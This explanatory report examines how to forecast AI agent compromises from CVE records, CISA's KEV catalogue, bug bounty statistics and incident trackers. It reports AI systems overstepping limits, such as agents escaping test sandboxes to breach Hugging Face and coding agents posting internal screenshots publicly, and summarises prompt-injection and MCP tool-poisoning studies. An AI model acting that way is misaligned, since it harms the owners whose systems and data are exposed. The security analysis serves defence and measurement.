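# Forecasting AI agent compromises from vulnerability disclosures and incident reports

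## What is a compromise of an AI agent, and who records it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act for a person or company, for example by running code, sending mail, editing files or calling other services. An agent compromise occurs when an attacker makes a deployed agent, or the software that runs it, act against its owner or user. One such case came to light in June 2026. According to the *AI Security Incident Tracker*, a running list kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, attackers took over up to 20,225 Instagram accounts because Meta's account-recovery chatbot attached the attackers' email addresses to other people's accounts without checking ownership.

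Forecasts of how many AI agent compromises the next year will bring, and how bad they will be, have to start from public records: catalogues of software flaws, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws (bug bounties), and databases of incidents. These records cover related subjects that overlap, and none is a register of agent compromises.

### What an agent consists of, and how attackers get in

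The model is one part of an agent. It takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. A framework, which is ordinary software, carries out each request, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and login tokens, let the agent act in its owner's name. Memory is text that the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one.

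Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes sub-agents, software dependencies, permissions, and the version of nearly everything. They also point out that an agent assembles these parts while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. This makes some incidents hard to record, because the main public catalogue of flaws requires every entry to name an affected product, and a failure that arises only from the interaction of several sound parts has no obvious one.

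Attackers get in by roughly four routes. One is a conventional software flaw that gives them control of the framework or the server, without necessarily involving the model. For example, the server in PraisonAI, a framework for running several agents together, required no authentication, so anyone on the internet could reach its controls. According to PointGuard AI, scanners began probing for the flaw within four hours of its disclosure.

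Prompt injection can compromise an agent without a mistake of that kind. The attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a code comment, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and outside material as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

A third way to compromise an agent is through a malicious tool or package. A tampered add-on for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with more than 29,000 downloads a week, sent developers' login tokens to attackers for a month. Stolen credentials are a separate way, since anyone with a working token can act as the agent's owner without exploiting a vulnerability. PointGuard AI noted in September 2026 that password-stealing malware now also collects coding agents' tokens and MCP settings.

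Real attacks combine several routes, so counting them requires a rule for combined attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey, sorts attacks on agents into eight classes and assigns each attack one primary class based on its decisive mechanism. An attack is prompt injection if the boundary between instructions and data failed, and a tool attack if the attacker manipulated the tool's interface. For a compound event, the survey's first step is to determine whether the evidence supports one causal process or several separate attacks. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which planted text leads a coding agent to read its owner's cloud credentials and send them out. A conventional scheme would classify this only as prompt injection. The paper instead identifies three contributing failures, including an unvetted tool server and logs that could not connect the reading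 of the credentials with the sending. For forecasting, the sensible rule is to count the event once and record as many causes as the evidence supports, because otherwise a more detailed taxonomy would increase the number of compromises counted.

### From exposure to report

Between the first deployment of an agent and a line in a database there are several steps, and a different record covers each.

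| Link | What happens | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Owners deploy agents that attackers can reach | No register; only surveys and download counts |
| Vulnerability | A flaw exists, whether or not anyone knows | None |
| Discovery | A researcher or an attacker finds the flaw | Bug bounty reports, many of them private |
| Disclosure | Someone publishes the flaw | CVE records, NVD, security advisories |
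| Exploitation | Real attackers use it against real targets | KEV catalogue, attack monitoring |
| Incident | Harm or unauthorised access occurs | None directly; the victim may hold logs |
| Report | Someone tells a regulator, a journalist or a database | Incident databases, news, vendors' trackers |

Events can drop out at any step in the chain. For example, a company can pay the person who found a flaw and publish nothing, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes for agent flaws. Events can also skip steps. An attacker with a stolen token goes straight from exposure to incident, and a zero-day (a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available) may well be exploited before it is disclosed.

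Most of the public data covers the disclosure of flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier and a short record. Organisations authorised to assign identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many are vendors who write the records for their own products; others are research groups, bug bounty companies and national response teams. The number of CNAs grew from 24 in 2016 to more than 500 by May 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). More CNAs can lead to more records even if the number of flaws stays the same.

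The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set what CNAs may record, and several clauses affect agents. A CNA may not reject a flaw solely because it concerns AI. The vendor gets the first chance to assign an identifier, but if a flaw is already public and the vendor declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide. A vendor's reluctance therefore matters most while the flaw is still private. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which excludes agents that a company builds for its own use. General-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability under the rules, though a CNA may choose to treat a legitimate product that someone has turned malicious as one. Many compromises through malicious packages therefore fall outside the CVE catalogue.

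Another clause could matter a good deal for MCP. When several products are vulnerable because they follow the same specification, each known vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if the specification can be used securely. Otherwise, they all share one. The same weakness might therefore produce one record or fifty, depending on a judgment about the standard's design.

The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds product lists and severity scores to CVE records. NIST aimed to analyse every record until 15 April 2026, when, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, it began enriching only the flaws that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had already supplied one. A count that relies on NVD's product data will therefore have a break in spring 2026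 caused by this policy change rather than by attackers.

The severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. They don't measure how likely anyone is to use the flaw or the loss if they do. In September 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw scored 10.0 in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building agents, without customers having to do anything. US policy has moved away from using severity to decide how urgently to patch. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a June directive told federal agencies to patch by real-world risk. On 28 September the cybersecurity agency CISA ended its weekly bulletin of CVSS-based summaries, a change it tied to the same directive (CISA, 2026).

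CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is the closest thing to a public record of exploitation. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each listed vulnerability to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy such as an update. "Active exploitation" includes failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. It excludes scanning, security research and published proof-of-concept code, so the probing of PraisonAI would not have qualified. A flaw can therefore be listed without having any victims, and it gets one entry however many it has. The remedy condition also fits agents badly, because an update can fix a flaw in a server but cannot remove an agent's general susceptibility to planted text.

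The OECD defines an AI incident by harm, and so does the EU's AI Act in its reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise alone does not trigger this duty, so the agent flaws they cite fall outside it unless they cause a kind of harm the Act lists. Some compromises will never be noticed by anyone who could report them. In the hypothetical credential theft in *Clawed and Dangerous*, nobody notices for days because the logs show only normal-looking tool use. The AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues say may be too short for a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually.

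### Four test cases

A demonstrated flaw with no known victim is a vulnerability and does not count as an agent compromise. Within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents. In one of them, described in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), any browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail and calendar. In the same month, Google patched a flaw that would have let attackers put lasting malicious code into chatbots on its Dialogflow CX service, with no known customer compromise. Such flaws may have had victims whom nobody noticed. An explicit estimate of the reporting probability, the chance that an event that happened appears in a given record, is a better way to account for them than counting every demonstration as an attack.

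An exploited server that hosts agents counts as an agent compromise. In June 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications reach language models. The flaw let them run commands on the host machine and steal the keys stored there. Such a breach counts even if the model does nothing unusual, because the owner loses control of the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap, reliable methods such as phishing, credential theft and tampered software to sophisticated attacks on models, so a definition limited to novel AI attacks would probably exclude most of the problem. Only installations that run agents belong in the count, but they are hard to identify because gateways like LiteLLM also serve plain chat applications, and public notices of exploitation seldom describe what was running on the victim's machine.

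An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations on public pages of the code-hosting site GitHub. The developers had asked coding agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub's image upload for code reviews works only in a browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some of them posted their screenshots to public repositories instead. The images included customer billing records and a financial firm's treasury console. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes a smaller, similar case, in which an agent doing its normal job published a security firm's internal analysis on an open website.

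Both are incidents, and the GitHub leak is a large one, but neither is an agent compromise because no attacker made the agent do anything. If someone had planted the idea of public hosting in order to collect the images, the same leak would count as a compromise, and an outsider may be unable to check whether that happened.

The last case is an attacker who uses an agent to carry out the attack. In March 2026, researchers used an autonomous agent to get into the consultancy McKinsey's AI platform, where it reached 46.5 million chat messages. The researchers were not criminals, but as in a criminal attack, the agent did what its operators wanted, so it was not itself compromised. Such an attack counts as an agent compromise only if the target is also an agent. A criminal's agent that hijacks a company's customer-service agent therefore adds one to the total, but breaking into a payroll database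 does not.

An incident can also have no human attacker. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environments in which they were being tested and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. By that distinction, Hugging Face suffered a security breach and OpenAI had a safety failure. This incident is also excluded from the count because no outsider had taken control of the agents.

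PointGuard AI lists all of these together, which is reasonable for warning customers but risky to forecast from. Its tracker has thirteen entries for September 2026. By the definition above, seven describe flaws or demonstrations with no named victim, five describe agents that leaked data or broke into systems with no outside attacker, and one, the malware that collects agents' tokens, describes real attackers going after agents. At that month's rate, a year would have 156 "compromises" by the tracker's count but 12 by the definition. The trend would be wrong too, because it would follow how much research teams publish and how often AI laboratories' own tests go wrong.

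Mixing can also lower a forecast. The token-stealing entry covers an unknown number of machines, and the single entry for Meta's chatbot covers as many as 20,225 hijacked accounts. Keeping only the items on the list with a CVE identifier would remove most cases of credential theft, because a stolen password is not a flaw in a product.

### Three quantities to forecast

"How many agent compromises will there be?" can mean at least three things: how many vulnerabilities people will disclose, how many of those vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, and how many compromises will cause losses. Each question matters more than the one before it, but the records for answering it are worse.

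The three need not move together. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecast about 43,757 CVE records for the year. By the end of April, publications were running 46% above that forecast. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that had scaled up their output, rather than to a sudden decline in software security. The KEV catalogue also grew quickly, with 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). But it still adds only hundreds of entries a year, against tens of thousands of CVE records, and it doesn't record how many victims each flaw had.

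Losses can rise without any new flaws because owners deploy more agents and give them wider permissions. They can also fall while disclosures increase, if researchers find the flaws before attackers do and owners install the fixes.

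## What do CVE records show about AI agent software?

The CVE catalogue has no field that marks a record as concerning an AI agent. Anyone counting agent flaws has to choose search terms or a list of products, and the count depends heavily on that choice. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched for one protocol and ended up with 24 records. In August 2026 the security company Expel was tracking more than 1,250 records across the products of 50 AI vendors, including some products that do not run agents.

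### From 119 keyword matches to 24 flaws

He et al. searched CVE records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026 for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119. Removing duplicates, withdrawn records and identifiers reserved without published details left 108. They then read the descriptions and removed 72 records that did not clearly refer to the AI protocol, since "MCP" is also used in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control systems and healthcare. They removed another eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and described no flaw in an MCP server, client or library, and four that had incomplete information or an unconfirmed status. The remaining 24 are a fifth of the original matches, so a forecaster who fitted a trend to the raw search results would mostly be tracking flaws in unrelated products.

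The dataset also lacks some records that belong in it. In their review of earlier work, He and colleagues mention a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, an official tool for the protocol, and cite a report by the security company JFrog on another in a program called mcp-remote. Both flaws have CVE identifiers from 2025, but neither is among the 24, although the researchers write that they kept every known high-severity case from public advisories. Their quality check could easily have missed these omissions because it covered only records that the search had returned and they had then excluded. Two researchers reviewed 30 of those records and judged the exclusions right, with 96.7% agreement.

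Of the 24 records, 14 are rated Critical, seven High, two Medium and one Low, so 87.5% are in the top two bands. He and colleagues think this share is high for software in general, but they warn against relying on the comparison because the sample is small (each record is about four percentage points) and includes only what people chose to disclose. They suggest that MCP servers often have privileged access to files and databases, which makes an ordinary mistake more damaging. Researchers may also seldom request an identifier for a trivial flaw in a new product. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

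Most of the flaws are of familiar kinds. Command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command, accounts for seven records. Path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folder, accounts for five, and other remote code execution for four. In 18 of the 24 cases, the software used outside input without checking it properly. Eleven flaws are in servers, eight in clients and five in the development kits (SDKs) that programmers build on. He and colleagues note that attackers can exploit the server flaws without involving a language model. Long experience with injection flaws in web servers should therefore help in forecasting these flaws, but prompt injection has no comparable history.

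CVE records are an awkward unit to count. Three of the Critical records are in one product, Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control program Git. Two others are in MCP's TypeScript SDK, where a single flaw can affect every project built on the SDK. Two records describe different products that lack the same protection against DNS rebinding, which lets a web page reach a program on the visitor's own machine. He and colleagues attribute both to a gap in the MCP specification. Under the CVE Program's rule on shared specifications, a stricter view of that specification could have led to a single record for both.

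The paper describes the collection as an initial research resource. It notes that deciding whether a flaw belongs to an MCP component takes judgment, and that no search can find flaws that vendors fixed without disclosing them. Most records give only the year of disclosure, so the collection can't be used to measure a monthly trend.

### How many of the flaws have attackers used?

Expel reported exploit evidence for 4.2% of its records, which would be about 52 flaws. Its definition of evidence is much broader than attacks. It includes news of exploitation and KEV entries, but also vendors' own advisories, published proof-of-concept code and scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

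An advisory ordinarily confirms that a flaw exists, not that anyone has attacked it, although Expel labels the advisories a "vendor exploitation confession". One of the three flaws that Expel lists for Anthropic's Claude tools has an EPSS score of 0.97%. The three for OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant used through messaging apps, score between 2.44% and 8.02%. EPSS scores are predictions, so a forecaster who treated the 4.2% as a measured rate of exploitation would partly be basing one forecast on another.

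Expel's counts of flaws with exploit evidence probably cover only the flaws it chose to write about. For each of the ten products it profiles, the count equals the number of flaws it describes, which is six for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, and three for each of the others. Its record totals are also inconsistent. For example, LangChain, a programming framework for agents, has 82 records in the summary table and 55 in the text.

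The KEV catalogue is stricter because it includes only vulnerabilities that have been actively exploited. Its entries have no label for AI agents either, so they have to be counted by product name. Published notices include at least nine entries for agent software between May 2025 and September 2026, across three products.

Five of the nine are for Langflow. Paganini reported the earliest on 6 May 2025 in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2025). CISA added another on 25 March 2026 (GCVE's copy of the catalogue's record, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026) and one more on 21 May (GajShield, *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV*, 2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, reported the other two, on 9 July in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and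 on 6 August in *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026).

The model gateway LiteLLM has three entries. Paganini (2026) reported one on 11 May in *BerriAI LiteLLM*. The June entry appears in ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities to KEV*, and the 2 September entry appears in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The ninth entry is for n8n, a workflow automation platform that people also use to build agents. Paganini (2026) reported it on 12 March in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*.

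| Product | CVE records (Expel) | With exploit evidence (Expel) | KEV entries in the notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 161 | 3 | 1 |
| Langflow | 121 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenClaw | 102 | 3 | none |
| Flowise (visual agent builder) | 96 | 3 | none |
| LangChain | 82 | 3 | none |
| Gradio (web interfaces for models) | 54 | 3 | none |
| Claude tools | 50 | 3 | none |
| Hugging Face | 39 | 3 | none |
| LiteLLM | 35 | 3 | 3 |
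| Ollama (runs models locally) | 30 | 3 | none |

The number of CVE records is a poor guide to which of these products get attacked. n8n has the most records but one KEV entry, while LiteLLM has the second fewest records and three entries. Remote access may explain the difference. Langflow and LiteLLM usually run as servers that other machines connect to, so attackers can search for them remotely. Expel traces all six of its Langflow flaws to parts of the server that run code or workflows without properly checking who sent the request. Claude Code, by contrast, runs on a developer's own machine. OpenClaw fits this explanation less well, because its users host it themselves, yet Expel cites news reports of exploits against it.

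Eight of the nine entries date from before September, and they make up about 1% of the 770 records in the table, compared with 4.3% for Expel's wider evidence. Both figures are probably too low. On 1 September 2026, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* attacks on a Langflow flaw that is in neither Expel's six nor the five KEV entries. The KEV flaws that the sources describe are conventional ones, such as code injection or a missing authorisation check, and none is prompt injection.

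The count also depends on what qualifies as agent software. The September additions included Kestra, which automates workflows, and Starlette, a general-purpose web library for Python. Help Net Security reported a March entry for the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner for developers, which Expel files under LiteLLM. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that in November CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, an AI tool for annotating medical images, that AI agents had exploited to take control of machines. That entry should be excluded because the agents were the attackers and the target was not an agent. Including all four would raise the total from nine to thirteen, still a small part of a catalogue that grows by hundreds of entries a year.

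### Flaws that get no CVE record

When a company runs an agent on its own servers, it can fix a flaw without customers having to do anything, so the usual reason for publishing, which is to tell owners to update, no longer applies. Vendors sometimes publish anyway, as Microsoft did with its Azure AI Foundry flaw. But nobody has to request a CVE identifier, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a paper on AI security reporting. Expel's Claude count gives an idea of what is missing, since all 50 records concern the tools around the model, such as Claude Code, even though Expel considers prompt injection the most severe kind of exploitation for Claude.

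Bieringer and colleagues explain why weaknesses in the model itself are harder to catalogue. CVE records are designed for specific bugs in specific software that people can inspect and fix. Owners usually keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders often cannot reproduce a reported flaw. Most weaknesses are common to many models, so a separate record for each affected model would add little. The cause may be polluted training data, a model reused from another company, or code, and it may be impossible to prove which. There may also be no fix, which undermines the usual arrangement where a researcher keeps a flaw private for an agreed time while the vendor repairs it. A flaw's severity also depends on where the model is used. If an attacker can make an image classifier confuse red with green, that is a serious danger in a self-driving car but a nuisance at a supermarket checkout.

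Bieringer and colleagues conclude that adapting the existing system is "doomed to fail". They want AI security reports to record which weaknesses attackers exploit, since nearly all models are already known to have them. They also want an independent body to oversee the reporting, and companies to share harmful inputs in batches so that everyone can prepare defences. Such reports would help forecasters a lot.

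Their stronger claim doesn't hold for agent software as a whole. The Langflow and LiteLLM entries show that the CVE system handles conventional flaws in agent software much as it does elsewhere. The catalogue also includes some prompt injection, when it works through a bug that a vendor can fix. According to He and colleagues, an attacker could have used planted text to exploit one of the flaws in Anthropic's Git server. The CVE record covers the server's failure to check its input, but no record covers the model's readiness to follow the planted text, even though the CVE Program's rules forbid rejecting a flaw merely because it concerns AI.

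Vendors reject other reports because they do not consider the reported behavior a flaw. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested attacks in which a malicious MCP server hides instructions in the tool descriptions that an agent reads. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each through eleven agent frameworks and once with no framework. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid trials. In about two thirds of the successes, the agent issued the call that the attacker wanted, but contact with the attacker's server was not confirmed. In 12.1% of the successes, a planted secret was confirmed to have reached that server. The success rate depended mainly on the model, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. No framework checked the tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

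Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP SDK replied that the application should protect against tools whose definitions change after approval by reviewing each tool call. LangChain answered one of its two reports by saying that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server supplies. The other report described a way around LangChain's input checks, and LangChain called the behaviour "functioning as intended". Microsoft's security team rejected a report on its AutoGen framework because the attacker would already need to control the MCP server, and AutoGen's documentation tells users to treat such servers as trusted. The company deepset gave a similar answer for its Haystack framework and expects users to vet outside servers, though it agreed to make its documentation clearer.

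The vendors' position is defensible. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner for tool descriptions caught only 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions, so no framework could have fixed the weakness with a quick patch. But when each organisation passes the responsibility to another, the flaw usually gets no CVE record. Five reports from one team are too few to estimate how often vendors refuse, but they show that the number of CVE records can depend heavily on what vendors consider their responsibility. If every framework's maintainers had accepted the weakness as a flaw in their product, it could have produced eleven CVE records, with no change in what attackers were doing.

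### Deployed servers and recorded flaws

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys could see more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints in May 2026. Dividing that by the 24 flaws that He and colleagues found gives about one CVE record for every 875 servers. This ratio means very little, because a record describes a product, which may run on thousands of servers or on one, and 13 of the 24 records are in clients and SDKs. Many public servers are also probably one developer's own work, and software that nobody else can obtain should not get a CVE identifier.

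Testing the servers gives a better comparison. In four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories and certificate logs, and checked which of them answered as MCP servers. Padilla confirmed 640 and ran automated security tests on 414 of them, then checked the serious findings by hand and filed 68 as GitHub Security Advisories, about one for every six servers tested. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared, and the other 49 were still under embargo. In about ten weeks, Padilla had found nearly three times as many flaws as He and colleagues had found in CVE records covering fourteen months. If all 68 advisories received CVE identifiers, one researcher's work would almost quadruple the number of MCP records.

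The one-in-six rate may not hold for MCP servers in general. The tests left out servers that refused the first probes, which may be better defended than the rest, and they could not reach servers that run only on a user's own computer, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. Padilla also wrote the testing software and judged its findings alone. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran code-analysis programs over 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. These programs flag risky patterns in code without showing that an attacker could use them, so the figure is a better guide to how many possible vulnerabilities researchers could investigate than to how many servers an attacker could take over.

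Attackers can use some servers with no credentials and without exploiting a software flaw. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. A server without OAuth may still require a key or a password, but in the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools to anyone without a credential. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% had no authentication. Unless the product's defaults are to blame, an open server is the owner's configuration mistake, and a CVE record would not be appropriate.

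The number of exposed servers is also hard to pin down. Registries list far more servers than scanners find, and one study that Padilla cites analysed 67,057 registry entries. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, but only nine of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical were missing. Forecasters would therefore measure exposure better by counting the days each server spends online, with a separate count for those rated critical, than by relying on the size of a single scan.

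## What do bug bounty reports add?

Flaws in agents that companies run on their own servers seldom get CVE records, but researchers report many of them through bug bounty programmes. Bounty records can therefore cover part of what the CVE catalogue leaves out. They also include details that no catalogue has, such as how often two people found the same flaw and what the company was willing to pay for it. Companies keep most of these records private, though.

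### From submission to payout

A company starts a programme by publishing its scope, which lists the products researchers may test and the kinds of flaw that do and don't earn money. Some companies receive reports directly, while others use a platform such as HackerOne to pass on reports and handle payments. Researchers, often called hunters, submit their reports privately. Staff then triage them by checking that each flaw is real and in scope and deciding how severe it is. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the file-transfer program curl, wrote in his blog post *curl bug-bounty stats* that researchers normally rate a problem several degrees worse than curl's security team does. If two people report the same flaw, the company normally pays only the first and marks the other report as a duplicate. It then fixes the flaw and decides whether to publish anything.

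Outsiders see few bug bounty reports. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers payment data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Another 45 public programmes gave no detailed information on rewards, and HackerOne did not disclose how many private programmes it ran. The curl project is unusual because it wants every report, including the wrong ones, made public once the team has dealt with it, so much of the evidence on AI-generated reports comes from curl.

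The last step is especially weak for AI agents, as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft showed by keeping some payments quiet. Scope matters just as much, because reports about an AI product begin to arrive when a company adds it to its programme, even if the product has not changed for a year.

### What HackerOne's figures can and cannot show

HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments between July 2025 and June 2026, or about $970 per report. Valid reports about AI systems rose by 222% in two years. HackerOne's CEO, Kara Sprague, said that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled over two years (Zorz, 2026). Together, these figures imply that valid AI reports per programme with AI in scope rose by about 61%, so a good part of the growth came from companies opening their AI products to bug hunters.

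By contrast, the previous edition (HackerOne, 2025) reported a 210% rise in AI vulnerability reports and a 270% rise in AI programmes, which implies that reports per programme fell by about 16%. It also reported a 540% rise in prompt injection reports.

The figures in the two editions don't fit together as one series. If both had counted programmes in the same way, the number of AI programmes would have fallen by nearly half between them, which is hard to believe while AI products were spreading. The definitions or the periods must differ. A forecaster should use one edition's series and treat its growth rates with suspicion, because HackerOne sells AI security testing and growth from a very small number can produce a large percentage.

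The report categories also differ in how closely they relate to agent compromise. In the 2026 edition, reports of system prompt leakage (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) rose by 557%, misinformation by 455% and improper output handling by 264%. Giving false information does not mean a model has been turned against its owner, and a leaked prompt alone gives an attacker no control. Improper output handling, where software uses model output without checking it and may even run it, is much closer to an agent compromise.

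### New findings, duplicates and prices

Bounty data could give a forecaster three signals. The most obvious is the rate at which hunters find new, valid flaws. Maillart and colleagues modelled how one hunter's finds dry up. In their model, the probability of each further find in a programme is a constant fraction β of the one before (β is less than 1), while the reward changes by a factor Λ. The expected payoff at the kth find is

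U(k) = P(k) × R(k),

where P(k) is the probability of getting that far and R(k) is the money earned by then.

In the HackerOne data, P(k) fell as k^−1.85 for a hunter within one programme, while earnings rose as k^1.40. Their product, the payoff, therefore shrank as k^−0.45, so going from 10 finds to 20 cut it by about a quarter. Across all programmes together, the payoff grew slightly, as k^0.19. Hunters therefore do better by moving to other programmes, and the paper found that they do. In its simplest analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. With a constant β, the model would make P(k) fall exponentially, which is eventually faster than the power-law decline in the data.

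A programme's overall rate of discoveries fell with time since launch roughly as t^−0.4. If that curve held exactly, a programme would receive about 44% of its first-year findings in the first three months, and about half as many findings in its second year as in its first. This matters for AI figures because many AI programmes are new. A burst of reports after a launch is mostly an effect of the launch, and the later decline is partly due to hunters leaving, so the decline is weak evidence that the software has become safer. The curve is an average over 35 programmes up to early 2016, and individual programmes can differ from it a lot. Twitter's rate of discoveries stayed almost constant, while that of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

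Maillart and colleagues also found that programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. They take this as support for an older theory that each tester brings a different mindset and so finds flaws others miss. They may be right, but software with more flaws probably also attracts more hunters, so a company can't infer from this ratio how many more flaws it would find by doubling its own crowd.

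Duplicate reports are the second signal. If hunters search independently, analysts can use the overlap between their reports to estimate how many flaws nobody has reported. The more often hunters report the same flaws, the fewer are probably left.

Estimates of how often different people independently find the same vulnerability vary considerably. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including many in Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% are found independently at least twice within a year.

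The two studies measured different things. A stockpile probably holds flaws that are hard to find, because its owners want them to last, and Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if someone published it. A vendor's bug tracker also records private duplicates, and popular browsers and phones attract many hunters who look in the same places. But trackers also undercount rediscovery, because nobody can find a flaw in the current version after the vendor has fixed it. The rate for popular agent software is probably nearer the higher estimate, because many people are now searching it with similar tools. For an obscure agent that one company built for itself, even the lower estimate may be too high.

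The third signal is price. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction that Ozment proposed, in which the reward for the next flaw starts at R₀ and grows steadily until someone reports one:

R(t) = R₀ + εt.

A bug hunter who waits to report a flaw earns more, but may lose the reward if someone else reports it first. The reward at the time of the report is therefore a rough measure of the cost of finding the next flaw.

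Ordinary bounties give less precise information, because the company fixes the price in advance, mostly by severity. If nobody claims a $20,000 reward for a year, either the flaw costs more than that to find or nobody has looked. Maillart and colleagues found, however, that later discoveries pay more. By their fitted curve, a programme's hundredth flaw earns about three and a half times as much as its first.

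Companies also seem to be paying more for each AI flaw. HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* gives a 339% rise in total rewards for valid AI vulnerabilities from 2024 to 2025, while reports rose 210%, so the average reward grew by about 42%. The flaws may have been harder to find or more serious, or companies may have decided to pay more.

### What AI-generated submissions did to the signals

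The best-documented case is curl. According to daniel.haxx.se, its bounty programme began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years the team confirmed more than 15% of submissions, but from 2025 it confirmed fewer than 5%, because people were submitting plausible reports of flaws that a language model had made up. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March without resuming payments.

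daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April post, says the confirmation rate was again 15–16%, report volume had doubled, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. By May the project was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024 and twice as many as in 2025. If the 2024 confirmation rate was about 15%, these rates can be used to calculate a rough index of confirmed flaws.

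| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions (2024 = 100) | 100 | 200–250 | 400–500 |
| Share confirmed | about 15% | under 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed flaws (2024 = 100) | 100 | under 85 | about 400–530 |

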